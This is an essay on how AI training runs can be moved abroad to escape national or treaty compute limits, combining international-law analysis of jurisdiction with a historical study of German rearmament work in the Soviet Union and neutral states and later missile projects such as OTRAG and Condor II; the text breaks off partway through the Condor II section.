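# Moving AI Development Abroad to Escape National and Treaty Limits

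## How AI work can move abroad and what law can follow it

Offshore development means doing work abroad that the home state bans, caps or allows only under licence. In artificial intelligence, the work most likely to move is the training run, a continuous computation that produces a model. Large runs attract lawmakers' attention because they need a great many specialised chips for weeks or months, and because their size can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. States and treaties can therefore set limits in FLOP. But processing power, known as compute, is for sale in many countries, and a firm can use it remotely.

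Suppose a state refuses one of its firms a licence for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The firm rents chips in a country that has no such limit, sends its code and training data over the network, and has its model three months later. Its engineers stay at home, no chips cross a border, and the data center's owner breaks no local law. Whether the firm has broken the law at home depends on how the state worded the limit and on whether the run still has a jurisdictional hook, meaning a tie to the state that international law accepts as a reason for regulating the run. The usual candidates are the place of the work, the nationality of whoever does it, the ownership of the company, the origin or location of the chips, and the market where the model is sold.

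### Three routes abroad

The firm in the example rented its compute. It could also have moved the run to its own data center abroad, or given the work to a foreign subsidiary or partner. Each route requires different things to cross a border, which affects what a customs officer, a bank or an export-control agency could notice.

| Route | What must cross the border | What can stay where it is |
|---|---|---|
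| Own data center abroad | Money, code, training data, and chips unless the host country already has them | Most staff, finished model weights |
| Rented compute abroad | Payment, code, training data | Chips, staff, finished model weights |
| Subsidiary or partner abroad | Know-how, as code or in the heads of staff, and usually money | Chips if the partner has or rents them, data if it gathers its own, finished model weights |

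Chips are bulky and traceable, but a firm can rent them instead of moving them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that a customer anywhere in the world can rent a chip's processing power over the internet, and that Chinese companies have trained models this way on chips in Southeast Asia. Everything else is easier to move. The weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, would fill about two terabytes for a model with a trillion of them at two bytes each, which fits on a single disk. They may not need to move at all. The firm can leave them on the foreign servers and let customers at home query the model over the network, which is a problem for any rule that applies only once the model enters the country.

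Using a subsidiary or partner differs from the other two routes because it changes who does the work. The new company still needs chips, its own or rented, so a firm can combine this route with either of the others. The separate company adds legal distance between the run and the company that the home state refused. The weak point is staff, because a partner without much experience of large runs will probably need people from the parent, and laws that apply by nationality can follow them abroad.

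### The grounds on which a state may regulate

The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of US law, listed most of the accepted grounds in its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987). The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, also reviewed them in 2006.

- Territory: a state may regulate conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" on its soil, in the wording of the *Restatement*. The country with the chips clearly has this hook. The home state may have it too, since engineers who write the code and start the job from their desks do some of the work there. Whether that share is "substantial" is open to argument.
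- Nationality: a state may regulate its nationals abroad, and the Commission counts corporations, ships and aircraft among them as well as people. Common-law countries tend to use this ground in criminal law only for very serious offences.
- Effects: a state may regulate conduct abroad that has, or that someone intends to have, a substantial effect at home. A model on sale in the home market has an obvious effect there. One that sits unused on a foreign server has hardly any. The Commission described this ground as more controversial in criminal law than territory or nationality.
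- Protection of the state: a state may act against certain conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens its security. A run that trains a model for an attack on the state would seem to qualify, and a rival's ordinary commercial run probably would not.
- Universality: any state may act against a few crimes under international law, with no link to the crime at all. Training an AI model is not among them.

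This list doesn't include the ownership of a company or the origin of a chip, so a state that relies on either has to connect its claim to one of the accepted grounds. A licence condition that the state attaches to a chip before export falls under territory, because the chip was still in the country at the time. According to Tan, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, had the power to limit remote use of American chips through such conditions but had historically not used it. A claim over a chip made abroad with American tools is harder to fit under one of the accepted grounds.

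Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, similarly questions whether clearing a dollar payment through a US bank account really ties a foreign deal to the United States. The 2018 edition of the *Restatement* requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates, and Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase further. He also notes that it leaves room for new grounds for jurisdiction if enough states come to accept them. The origin of chips might one day become such a ground, but for now it looks contestable.

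Several states will often have grounds to claim jurisdiction over the same training run, and no settled rule determines whose law prevails. The 1987 *Restatement* told states not to regulate unreasonably and presented this as customary international law. Its successor kept reasonableness only as a guide for US courts interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the principle for it to count as custom, though he thinks broader principles, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs, still rule out the most extreme claims of jurisdiction.

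### Making a rule and enforcing it

Everything so far concerns jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the power to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience by searching, seizing or arresting. Lawyers place a court's power to hear a case between the two. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave the classic statement of the difference between prescribing and enforcing in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

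On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could try him because no rule forbade it. States had "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad, and in this case the offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the law treats like Turkish soil.

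The Court was strict about enforcement, saying that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Even a warship that came upon such a collision could not lawfully send an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence.

Loder objected, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, to the permissive half of the judgment, which allows a state to do whatever no treaty or settled custom forbids. Later practice has arguably moved somewhat towards his view, since states now usually defend a law on conduct abroad by citing one of the accepted grounds. The strict half has lasted better. In 2006 the International Law Commission repeated that a state may not investigate crimes or arrest suspects in another state without that state's consent, though it recorded that some states had abducted suspects anyway.

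For the rented training run, the home state can therefore forbid its firms to exceed the cap anywhere in the world, and the law would rest on nationality, a well-established ground. But it cannot send inspectors into the foreign data center, copy the usage logs or switch off the machines unless the host agrees. Without that agreement, it can enforce the law only through what remains within its borders: the firm's offices and bank accounts, the staff who live there or come home, and the customers. Turkey could try Demons because his ship put in at Constantinople. If a firm moves its people and money along with its compute, the home state may have a valid law that it cannot enforce.

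### States outside a treaty

A treaty's limits may likewise not reach AI work that moves to a state outside the treaty. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Under Article 35, a duty arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state accepts it expressly and in writing. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a commentary on the Convention, traces the consent rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it is not absolute. Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to still bind outside states by becoming customary international law. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

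If forty states agree by treaty to cap training runs, a forty-first that hasn't joined may host as many as it likes, but firms from the forty may still be barred from training there. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise, so drafters who want to cover nationals and companies abroad should say so in the text. If they do, each party owes the others a law that covers its own firms everywhere, and Article 27 prevents it from citing its domestic law to justify not having one. A firm that trains in the forty-first state could then be in breach of its home law, even though the host state has done nothing wrong. If the home state never passed such a law, it might be in breach of the treaty while the firm has broken no law.

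### Which state a company belongs to

Nationality is a fairly reliable basis for applying a state's law to people, most of whom have one passport. A company's nationality is less clear because it can depend on where the company was incorporated, where its managers run it, or who owns its shares. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice (1970) decided after Belgium sued Spain.

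The company was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to build an electricity system in Catalonia. Its subsidiaries, some Canadian and others Spanish, supplied most of the region's power when the Spanish Civil War broke out, according to the International Court of Justice. Belgium said that Belgians held 88 percent of the holding company's shares, largely through other companies, but Spain disputed this. In 1948 a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, and by 1952 a new Spanish company had bought the business at auction. Belgium wanted compensation for the shareholders.

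In the Barcelona Traction case, Belgium lost its claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders because the company was Canadian. For diplomatic protection, the right of a state to take up its nationals' claims against another state, the International Court of Justice assigned a company to the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office. The judges acknowledged that some states also consider the seat of management or majority ownership, but found that no such test had won general acceptance. They also worried that if ownership counted, the owner of 1 percent would have as good a claim to protection as the owner of 90 percent, and that several governments might pursue the same grievance, especially since shares change hands often.

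The ruling settles who may bring a claim for a company but leaves open who may regulate one, and it does not ban ownership tests. The judges cited the enemy-property laws of the two world wars, under which governments looked behind a company to its owners, even when the company formally had their own nationality. They also noted that domestic courts "lift the corporate veil", setting aside the separation between a company and its owners, to stop the evasion of legal requirements, among other purposes.

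When a firm subject to a cap incorporates a subsidiary abroad to train AI, the subsidiary is by default a national of the host state. The home state can pass a law that reaches the subsidiary through its ownership, but must then defend that law against the host's objections. Or it can regulate the parent, which is indisputably its own national, and forbid it to fund, staff or supply the training run. The second option seems legally safer, though it does little about a subsidiary that already has the money, staff and supplies it needs.

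### Arbitrage, breach and evasion

Moving work abroad may be entirely lawful. In jurisdictional arbitrage, a firm chooses a place, a company or a supplier so that the stricter law does not apply, and it breaks no law by doing so. In May 2026, Tan called Chinese firms' rental of American chips "perfectly legal" under US law at the time. In a breach, the rule applies wherever the work happens, and the actor does it anyway. Germany did this when it worked on weapons at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union while the Treaty of Versailles restricted its armed forces.

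Evasion by concealment means hiding the fact that determines whether a rule applies. Smugglers, for example, hide where a chip is going. Tan lists similar methods for rented compute: a customer can hide its owner behind shell companies, its location behind a virtual private network, and the size of a run by splitting it across several clusters. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a breach, since a firm may hide a lawful rental from its competitors, and some breaches happen in the open. Concealment and arbitrage need different remedies. A legislature that wants to stop arbitrage has to change the rule, whereas stopping concealment requires better information, for instance from know-your-customer checks, which require a supplier to find out who is buying and for what purpose.

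Anyone who compares cases of relocated work, in weapons or in AI, needs the answers to five questions about each:

1. What did the law forbid, cap or license, and whose law was it?
2. What moved: equipment, people, money, data, or only the name of the company on the contract?
3. Which hook did the restricting state or treaty still have on the work?
4. Who could enforce the rule in practice, and did that depend on the host's consent?
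5. What stopped the work, if anything did? The answer may be a prosecution, but it may as easily be a change of government or a lack of money.

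## German weapons work in the Soviet Union and neutral states, 1922–1933

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed on 28 June 1919 after losing the First World War, left it with a small army, a small navy and no air force. Over the next fourteen years, the German armed forces (the Reichswehr) and several German arms firms moved part of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. None of these four states had joined the treaty. Whether work done abroad broke the treaty depended largely on a few words in the relevant article.

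### Bans on territory, on the state and on its nationals

Part V of the treaty contains the disarmament clauses. Some applied only on German soil, while others bound Germany wherever it acted.

| Article | What it banned | What it applied to | Did it cover work abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | Making or designing arms outside factories the Allies had approved | German territory, by implication | Probably not |
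| 170 | Importing arms, and making or exporting them for foreign buyers | German territory | No, but it covered shipments into and out of Germany |
| 171 | Making or importing poison gas and tanks | "in Germany" | No |
| 179 | Military missions abroad, and nationals who serve or instruct foreign forces | The state, which also had to restrain its nationals | Yes |
| 181, 190 | Submarines in the fleet, and warships beyond the permitted replacements | The state | Yes, if the ship was for Germany |
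| 191 | Building or acquiring submarines, even commercial ones | "in Germany" | No |
| 198 | Any military or naval air force | The state | Yes |

The arms articles appear in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, part of a US State Department edition with notes on how the Allies applied each clause. Article 168 ordered every arms works outside the approved list to close within three months, including places for the "design" of arms. It names no territory, but it presumably applied to works in Germany, since the Allies can't have meant every arms works in the world. A submarine drawing office was therefore probably illegal in Kiel, but the article did not cover one in The Hague.

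The treaty restricted submarines in two ways, both set out in the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. Article 191 banned building or acquiring submarines in Germany. Articles 181 and 190 kept submarines out of the German fleet, wherever they were built. A German firm that designed a submarine abroad for the Turkish navy broke neither rule.

The ban on an air force was much wider. Under Article 198, in the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, Germany's armed forces "must not include any military or naval air forces", and nothing limits this to German soil. Article 201 separately banned making aircraft, but only in German territory and only temporarily. German firms could build civil aircraft again from May 1922.

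In Article 179, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*, Germany promised not to send a military, naval or air mission to any foreign country. It also promised to take "appropriate measures" to stop its nationals from leaving to join a foreign force, help train one, or give military instruction abroad. The duty lay on the German state, so a German flying instructor in Russia risked a penalty only if German law provided one. The article doesn't mention receiving instruction, so it arguably didn't cover a German who went abroad as a pupil. The Allies, but not the Soviet Union, promised in return not to hire German instructors, though France could still recruit Germans for the Foreign Legion.

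### Where the inspectors could go

Article 205 allowed Allied inspectors to visit "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked (Office of the Historian, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). Germany had to supply any documents they requested. It also paid about 29 million gold marks for the three commissions, one each for the army, the navy and aviation.

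Disarmament inside Germany achieved a good deal. In a March 1935 speech, Adolf Hitler said that Germany had given up or destroyed 59 tanks, 315 submarines and 15,714 fighters and bombers, figures that the Office of the Historian reprints. The totals may be too high, because Hitler brought back conscription the same day and wanted to show that Germany had met its treaty obligations. Even so, they suggest why an officer who wanted to fly bombers or drive tanks would look abroad.

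The inspectors had no rights on Soviet, Dutch, Swedish or Swiss soil, and they left Germany early. The aviation commission closed in March 1922, though a smaller committee stayed until August 1926. The naval commission closed in September 1924 and the military one in January 1927. After that, Article 213 still required Germany to assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations ordered by majority vote (Office of the Historian, *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*). The article does not mention territory, so the Council could perhaps have demanded files held in Berlin on work in Russia. The Council never used this power against Germany.

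### How the Reichswehr came to Russia

Much of the early evidence comes from private papers and memoirs, because the participants destroyed most of their documents as they went along. Helm Speidel, an air force general who was one of the few officers who knew about the secret work between 1927 and 1933, wrote his account from memory. The editor's preface to Speidel's *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953) reconstructs how the contacts began.

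A German military mission made an exploratory visit to Moscow in 1921, some time after March. That September Leonid Krasin, a senior Soviet trade negotiator, held secret talks in Berlin with General Otto Hasse. Hasse ran the Truppenamt, which did the work of the general staff the treaty had abolished. He then travelled to Moscow to meet the Soviet chief of staff. In February 1922 the Bolshevik envoy Karl Radek apparently met Hans von Seeckt, the commander of the German army, with the approval of Chancellor Joseph Wirth. Radek wanted German help in building up the Soviet arms industry and training Soviet officers.

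Two months later, on 16 April 1922, the two governments signed the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored normal relations. The treaty was long rumoured to have a secret military annex. The preface to Speidel rejects this, citing a letter that Seeckt wrote in May 1922 as evidence that no military agreement existed then or in the months that followed. Seeckt wanted other governments to suspect one because he thought this would strengthen Germany's position.

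Some members of the German government opposed the arrangement. In July 1922 Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, soon to be ambassador in Moscow, warned the President and the Chancellor that even the appearance of a military tie would drive Britain back towards France. He seems to have changed his mind after becoming ambassador. According to the same preface, the decade's chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers all knew about the military side, so it is hard to treat the work as the private venture of a few officers. Article 179 was weak because it relied on the German government to restrain German nationals when that government was helping to send them.

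### The front company and the Junkers plant

The army needed a civilian name for its contracts, so it set up the Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen (GEFU), or "Company for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises", with offices in Berlin and Moscow. In 1925 GEFU became the Wirtschaftskontor, or WIKO. Its two main tasks were to help German firms start arms production in the Soviet Union, which Moscow was pressing for, and to obtain artillery shells that Germany could neither make at home nor get from the Allies.

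Ian Johnson, a military historian at the University of Notre Dame, says in the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson* that this first phase centred on transferring banned industrial production, especially of aircraft. Under a November 1922 contract, the aircraft maker Junkers took over a plant at Fili, near Moscow, and was running it by 1923. Krupp and the chemical firm Stoltzenberg also had concessions, with Stoltzenberg's covering poison gas.

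These ventures were mostly disappointing as businesses. By most counts, Junkers built fewer than two hundred aircraft at Fili. It fell out with the Soviet government over deliveries and with the Reichswehr over who should cover the losses. The Soviet government had taken the plant back by 1927. According to the preface to Speidel, the concessions as a group had only very partial success.

The industrial phase had a fairly strong legal position. A factory at Fili was outside Germany, so Articles 168 and 171 did not stop it, and Article 170 applied only when goods made there entered Germany. The shells that GEFU bought, which became notorious as the "300,000 Russian shells", did enter Germany, and any that landed in a German port broke the import ban.

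### Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka

From the mid-1920s, German work in the Soviet Union focused less on factories and more on training and testing, at three main sites. The largest was the flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow.

The German flying school in the Soviet Union began with a surplus of aircraft. In 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the German army ordered 100 planes from the Dutch maker Fokker, including 50 new D.XIII fighters. The crisis ended before the planes were due in 1924, and Germany could not legally import them. Hermann von der Lieth-Thomsen, a retired colonel who represented the Truppenamt in Moscow, signed a contract for the school on 15 April 1925. The airfield was ready that June, and German pilots began training in the spring of 1926. This is probably why some accounts date the school from 1925 and others from 1926.

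About 140 Germans worked at Lipetsk in a typical summer and about 40 in winter, alongside some 340 Soviet staff. The school's annual budget peaked at around 4 million Reichsmarks in 1929. By the time it closed, the school had trained about 120 fighter pilots and more than 300 ground crew. The number of pilots was more than three times the limit in a 1926 agreement between the Allies and Germany, which, according to the Office of the Historian, allowed at most 36 members of the army and navy to hold pilot's licences over six years.

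The German flying school at Lipetsk was also a test site. Besides the Fokkers, the Germans flew Albatros and Heinkel aircraft there, both German makes. Korrell's *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (2007) covers these aircraft. A Soviet air unit flying the R-1, a Russian adaptation of a British bomber, shared the base until the Red Army moved the unit to the Far East in the summer of 1929.

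Officers bound for Lipetsk formally left the Reichswehr before travelling and rejoined on their return, so on paper Germany's secret air arm was a group of private citizens abroad. This gave Germany a possible defence under Article 198, since civilians are not part of the armed forces, but the argument was weak because the army chose the men, paid for the school and took them back. The resignations offered no defence under Article 179, which covered civilians as well as soldiers, at least if they taught. Seven German instructors had also gone to the Soviet air force in 1924, which looks like a clear breach of that article.

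The tank school, Kama, lay near Kazan on the Volga. Some accounts date it from 1926, when the two sides agreed to set it up, and others from 1929, when it opened. It took up to a dozen German officers at a time, some for as long as two years, and trained about 30 specialists in all. Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall tested new tanks there, which broke no territorial clause. But the firms had already violated Article 171 by building the tanks in Germany, where they called them tractors.

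Tomka, the gas site, was near Volsk, also on the Volga. German and Soviet specialists tested chemical weapons there, along with ways of spreading them, including from aircraft. Its dates are less certain than those of the other two sites. Some accounts give 1928 to 1931, and others 1926 to 1933. Article 171 treats the use of gas as already prohibited, but the ban it imposes covers only manufacture and import in Germany, so tests on the Volga probably fell outside that ban.

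Some of the forbidden work stayed in Berlin. The treaty barred Germany from developing military aircraft, but by 1920 the defence ministry had set up offices to prepare for a future air force's test centres, according to *Erprobungsstellen der Luftwaffe*, a finding aid from the German federal archives (Bundesarchiv). These offices could pass for ordinary administration. The work that moved to Russia was mostly work that an inspector could see or hear, such as flying fighters.

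The Soviet government received largely knowledge in return. The New Books Network's *Faustian Bargain*, a page on Johnson's book of that name, lists training for Soviet officers, manufacturing expertise, an industrial base and military hardware. Soviet pilots trained at Lipetsk, where the two sides also worked on bombing methods. At Kama, Soviet officers seem to have mainly observed and assisted. *German-Soviet cooperation*, a page on a hobbyists' military history site, adds that Soviet visitors toured firms such as Junkers, Heinkel, Siemens and BMW, and that a German attaché found German manuals in wide use in the Red Army in 1933. That source is weak, but its account fits what Radek had asked for in 1922.

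### Companies in neutral states

In Russia, the German army was hiding something it was not allowed to have. The firms that went to the neutral Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland used locally registered companies as cover. Those companies did work that was lawful where it was done, for customers who were free to buy.

In July 1922 three German shipbuilders, Krupp's Germaniawerft, AG Vulcan and AG Weser, founded the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), or "engineering office for shipbuilding", as a Dutch company. Hans Techel, who had designed submarines for Krupp, led the technical side. The German navy backed the company with secret funds. The staff worked in Kiel, where Article 168 probably forbade them to design submarines, until they moved to The Hague in 1925.

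The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and had no law against designing submarines for foreign navies. Its shipyards also stood to gain from the orders. IvS was a Dutch company under the test of incorporation that the International Court of Justice later applied in *Barcelona Traction*. Its owners were German, but the Versailles clauses did not mention foreign subsidiaries.

IvS sold designs to foreign navies, and shipyards outside Germany built the submarines. A yard in Rotterdam built two for Turkey. A Spanish yard in Cádiz built a larger one, the E-1, and a Finnish yard in Turku built a small one that later became the *Vesikko*. German naval officers and engineers helped run the trials. Germany acquired no submarine, so the arrangement did not violate Articles 181, 190 or 191. The German crews' work is harder to defend under Article 179, at least where they instructed the buyers.

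After the First World War, Krupp gave the Swedish arms maker Bofors the use of its patents and designs in exchange for shares. By the mid-1920s it held roughly a third of the company, partly through a Swedish holding company. Swedish law allowed Bofors to make and export guns, and Krupp engineers worked there on artillery they could not lawfully have developed in Essen. Historians usually trace the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun to a Krupp team that had worked at Bofors, though it is less clear how much of the design the team finished in Sweden. In the mid-1930s the Swedish parliament tightened the rules on foreign ownership of arms makers, and Krupp sold its shares. By then the German government had openly repudiated the treaty's limits, and Krupp could do the work at home.

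Rheinmetall went further and took control of its foreign company. In 1929 it acquired a small factory at Solothurn in Switzerland, which developed automatic weapons from Rheinmetall designs, while the Austrian firm Steyr did much of the larger-scale production. The Swiss federal government had no general licensing system for private arms makers until a constitutional change in 1938. The German state had owned a majority of Rheinmetall since 1925. Part V of the treaty had no rule for tracing a company's ownership. Such a rule would have led from Solothurn through Rheinmetall to the German government, which the treaty bound directly.

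The company route was harder for the Allies to challenge than the base at Lipetsk, where they could accuse Germany of keeping a secret air force. To challenge IvS, they would have had to argue that a Dutch company's designs for a Turkish customer amounted to German rearmament, and little in the treaty's text supported that argument.

### The exposure of December 1926

The Russian work became public without any inspector uncovering it. Junkers, angry about its losses at Fili, circulated a memorandum about its dealings with the Reichswehr, and the material reached Social Democrats in the German parliament, the Reichstag. The *Manchester Guardian* published an account of the military dealings with Russia on 2 or 3 December 1926 (the preface to Speidel gives the 2nd, other accounts the 3rd).

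On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, raised the story in the Reichstag. According to the preface, many of his claims were right or half right, including those about the Junkers contract, the financing, GEFU, WIKO and the defence ministry's special group for Russia. He focused on three ships that had carried munitions from Leningrad to Stettin. He was otherwise vague about weapons work abroad, and his listeners would have learned very little about what went on at Lipetsk.

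The debate soon became a quarrel between Social Democrats and Communists. The Social Democrats argued that Soviet shells had killed German workers, since the army might have used them in street fighting. The Communist deputy Wilhelm Koenen dismissed the story as a fairy tale, and Chancellor Wilhelm Marx issued a denial. Marx's government lost a confidence vote the next day, but its successor in January was further to the right and no more inclined to stop the work. According to the preface, the army changed the pace of its Russian policy but not the principle behind it.

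The Allied response was weaker still. On 12 December, after the *Guardian* article and four days before Scheidemann spoke, Germany and five other governments signed a protocol in Geneva to withdraw the military inspectors on 31 January 1927. According to the Office of the Historian, more than a hundred disputes were open in June 1925, and over half had been settled by the time of the protocol. The signatories left fortifications and war materials to further talks. Germany had joined the League of Nations that September, and the Allies kept to their timetable, evidently valuing the new relationship more than a confrontation over Russia.

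The League's power of investigation, which replaced the inspectors, was tested once, over Hungary. On 1 January 1928 Austrian customs officers at the border station of Szentgotthárd seized five wagons of machine-gun parts from Italy, declared as "machine parts". Three neighbouring states asked the League Council to act. The Council could not establish where the parts were going, and in June it passed a resolution of regret. It would probably have struggled to investigate an airfield in central Russia, since it could not trace the destination of a shipment that customs officers had already seized.

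### The journalists' trial

German courts punished people who wrote about the secret air force. On 12 March 1929, the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by the aviation writer Walter Kreiser, under the name Heinz Jäger. Kreiser described a secret military section at an aircraft testing site near Berlin and hinted that some of its planes were not always in Germany. Prosecutors charged him and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with betraying military secrets.

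The defence pointed out that much of the material came from a public parliamentary record. The supreme court in Leipzig heard the case in closed session and sentenced Kreiser and Ossietzky to eighteen months in prison on 23 November 1931. It held that a citizen owed loyalty to his own country and could report illegal conduct only to the German authorities. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December, but the Nazis arrested him again two months later. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 after years of ill-treatment in concentration camps.

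Article 211 required Germany to bring its laws into line with the disarmament clauses and keep them there. Its courts instead used criminal law to protect a breach of those clauses. Any agreement that relies on insiders to report forbidden work abroad could face the same problem, since an engineer who exposes a secret training run may be prosecuted at home if the government approves of the run. The reports in 1926 had at least come from several sources: an aggrieved contractor, an opposition party, and a foreign newspaper, which German prosecutors could not reach.

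### What the work contributed, and why it ended

Johnson rates the Soviet contribution to German rearmament very high. Germany went from a few dozen combat vehicles to thousands of modern planes and tanks in six years, and the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, an article about his research, says this was possible only because of the partnership with the Soviet Union. The preface to Speidel is more measured but broadly agrees. It treats German preparation for rearmament with Russian help as the core of the relationship, and the air force work as the largest and most successful part of that preparation.

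It seems too strong to say that German rearmament was possible only because of the work abroad. The school at Lipetsk trained about 120 fighter pilots and Kama about 30 tank specialists, while the forces Germany sent to war in 1939 numbered in the millions. Popular accounts sometimes count Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank general, among Kama's graduates, though he may have visited only once, on an inspection. The factories that built the planes and tanks were in Germany and did most of their work after 1933, when the government paid for rearmament on a scale the Reichswehr could not have hidden. The industrial concessions in Russia, which might have supplied weapons in bulk, had largely failed by 1927.

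The Russian sites more plausibly saved Germany time. Pilots trained at Lipetsk could teach others when Germany revealed its new air force, the Luftwaffe, in 1935, and the tank firms had already made some of their mistakes at Kazan. Nobody can say with much confidence how many years this saved, because Germany would presumably have tried something else if Moscow had refused.

The submarines are the clearest case. The Finnish boat became the model for the small Type II and the Spanish one for the larger Type I. On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage, and up to 45 percent for submarines. The German navy commissioned its first new submarine, U-1, eleven days later. It had prepared parts in advance, but it could hardly have been so quick without a tested design, which IvS had produced through a company that was legal in its host country.

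The work in Russia ended for political reasons. By the early 1930s the Soviet government was improving its relations with the West, and Germany was seeking better relations with France. The Soviets were also unhappy with how little development work the Germans were doing at Lipetsk. In December 1932 the other powers at the Geneva disarmament conference accepted Germany's right to equality in armaments, which made secret schools abroad less necessary. Hitler, who took office the next month, was willing to rearm at home, and his hostility to communism made the partnership hard to sustain.

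The German sites in Russia closed during 1933. Some accounts say Lipetsk closed on 15 September, while Korrell says the Reichswehr left on 12 October. The first date may mark the end of operations and the second the final departure. The Red Army then opened its own flying school on the airfield. In March 1935 the German government announced that it had an air force, in open breach of Article 198, and brought back conscription. The League Council condemned the return of conscription but took no further action.

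## Later weapons projects moved to third countries

West Germany accepted arms limits in 1954, when it joined the Western European Union, a defence pact with six other states. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that the country would not make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons "in its territory". The promise also covered long-range missiles until the mid-1980s. Like the arms articles of Versailles, it did not cover what German companies built abroad.

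### OTRAG in Zaire and Libya

Lutz Kayser, an aerospace engineer from Stuttgart, founded Orbital Transport- und Raketen-Aktiengesellschaft (OTRAG) in the mid-1970s to launch satellites cheaply. Each rocket would be a bundle of identical, mass-produced units about 16 metres long and 27 centimetres across, with more units for heavier satellites. Kayser hoped to cut launch costs to a tenth of the usual figure. A rocket that can put a tonne into orbit could also carry a warhead a long way, though OTRAG always said that its purpose was civil.

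The West German government publicly accepted this, so the 1954 promise did not stop OTRAG from building rocket parts at home. But the company could not launch rockets there, because West Germany had no large empty area where they could safely come down. OTRAG probably moved abroad as much for this reason as for legal ones.

President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, leased OTRAG about 100,000 square kilometres in Shaba province, nearly the area of East Germany. OTRAG would pay rent once commercial launches began. The company built an airfield there in 1976 and fired three test rockets in 1977 and 1978.

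OTRAG advertised the project openly to private investors in West Germany, many of whom wanted the tax relief. The scale of the lease alarmed Zaire's neighbours once the press reported its terms. The Soviet Union accused West Germany of testing military missiles in Shaba. Little evidence for this emerged, but the West German government came to see OTRAG as a diplomatic liability.

Mobutu stopped the launches in 1979. He was trying to mend relations with Angola, from which rebels had twice invaded Shaba, and he relied on Western governments for loans and troops. The launch site had not yet earned any rent, so it was presumably easy to give up.

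OTRAG then moved to the desert near Sabha in Libya, where it was testing rockets again by 1981. This was worse for anyone worried about missiles, because Muammar Gaddafi's government wanted long-range weapons and had oil money to pay for them. The West German government had little influence in Tripoli but considerable influence over OTRAG, a German company with German shareholders. Under its pressure, OTRAG ended its work in Libya, and it made its last launch from northern Sweden on 19 September 1983. None of its eighteen launches had reached orbit. By some accounts, Libya kept some of the equipment and continued the work alone for several years without producing a usable missile.

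### Condor II in Argentina, Egypt and Iraq

The Condor began in the 1970s as an Argentine research rocket, with contract work by Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), a large West German aerospace company. After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, its air force planned a two-stage ballistic missile, the Condor II, that would carry about half a tonne roughly 1,000 kilometres. Argentina could not afford the project alone. Egypt and Iraq joined in 1984 or 1985, and Iraq, then at war with Iran, seems to have provided much of the money.

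Much of the expertise came from Europe through Consen, a group of companies based mainly in the Swiss canton of Zug. Former MBB staff helped run the group, hiring engineers and buying equipment for the three governments. As with IvS, the German-owned submarine office in The Hague, the company on the contract was based in a neutral country.

West German law required a licence to export missile parts or blueprints, but it placed few limits on a German engineer who worked in Argentina for a Swiss employer. The government tightened these rules only after the scandal over Rabta, a Libyan chemical weapons plant. In April 1987 seven governments, including West Germany's, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Each would use its own export law to restrict exports of technology for missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is not a treaty, and neither Switzerland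 nor the three customers belonged to it at the time.

Argentina supplied its air force's protection and a plant at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba. Iraq began building factories for its own version, the Badr-2000.

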